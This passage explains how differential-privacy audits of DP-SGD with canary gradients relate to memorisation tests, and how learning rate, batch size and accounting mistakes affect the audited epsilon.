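The result holds because the auditor sees the noisy gradient before DP-SGD multiplies it by η. The learning rate could still matter indirectly, by leading the model to parameters where a canary's gradient is shorter. Agrawal and colleagues ruled this out by giving every canary an artificial gradient of length exactly C throughout training. Their estimate therefore depends on q, T and σ, as the accountant's does.

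Memorisation tests instead examine the finished model and use real text. The learning rate η determines how far each example moves the parameters, and a model that has moved further towards fitting a phone number is more likely to output it. The audit and memorisation results can both hold because the audit concerns the worst-case evidence in the gradients, while the memorisation tests concern how much of that evidence affects the model's behaviour. A higher learning rate doesn't help an attacker who sees every gradient, but it may expose more secrets to an ordinary user of the model.

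With the calculated ε fixed at 8, the audit's estimate of ε rose with batch size, from 4.52 for batches of 1,024 to 6.11 for 2,048 and 6.68 for 4,096. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to smaller batches containing each canary less often, which makes the audit harder. The approximate formula supports a closely related explanation. The gap between the totals for included and excluded canaries, in units of the noise, is q√T/σ, which would be about 1.2, 1.5 and 1.6 for the three batch sizes if every run took 2,500 steps. At small σ, more of the privacy loss comes from rare events, which a sum over the whole run partly averages away. The lower estimate for small batches therefore reflects both a real difference in typical privacy loss and a weaker test, so it doesn't show that their true ε is lower than 8.

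Audits of this kind are better suited to finding mistakes than to choosing a learning rate. When Agrawal and colleagues doubled the number of steps without recalculating σ, the true ε rose to 12.1 and the audit returned 9.8, above the claimed 8. The audit also detected a sampling rate twice the one used in the privacy accounting, and noise scaled to half the actual clipping bound. To find out whether a new learning rate makes the released model reproduce more of its training data, one has to test the finished model with secrets that resemble the ones at risk.
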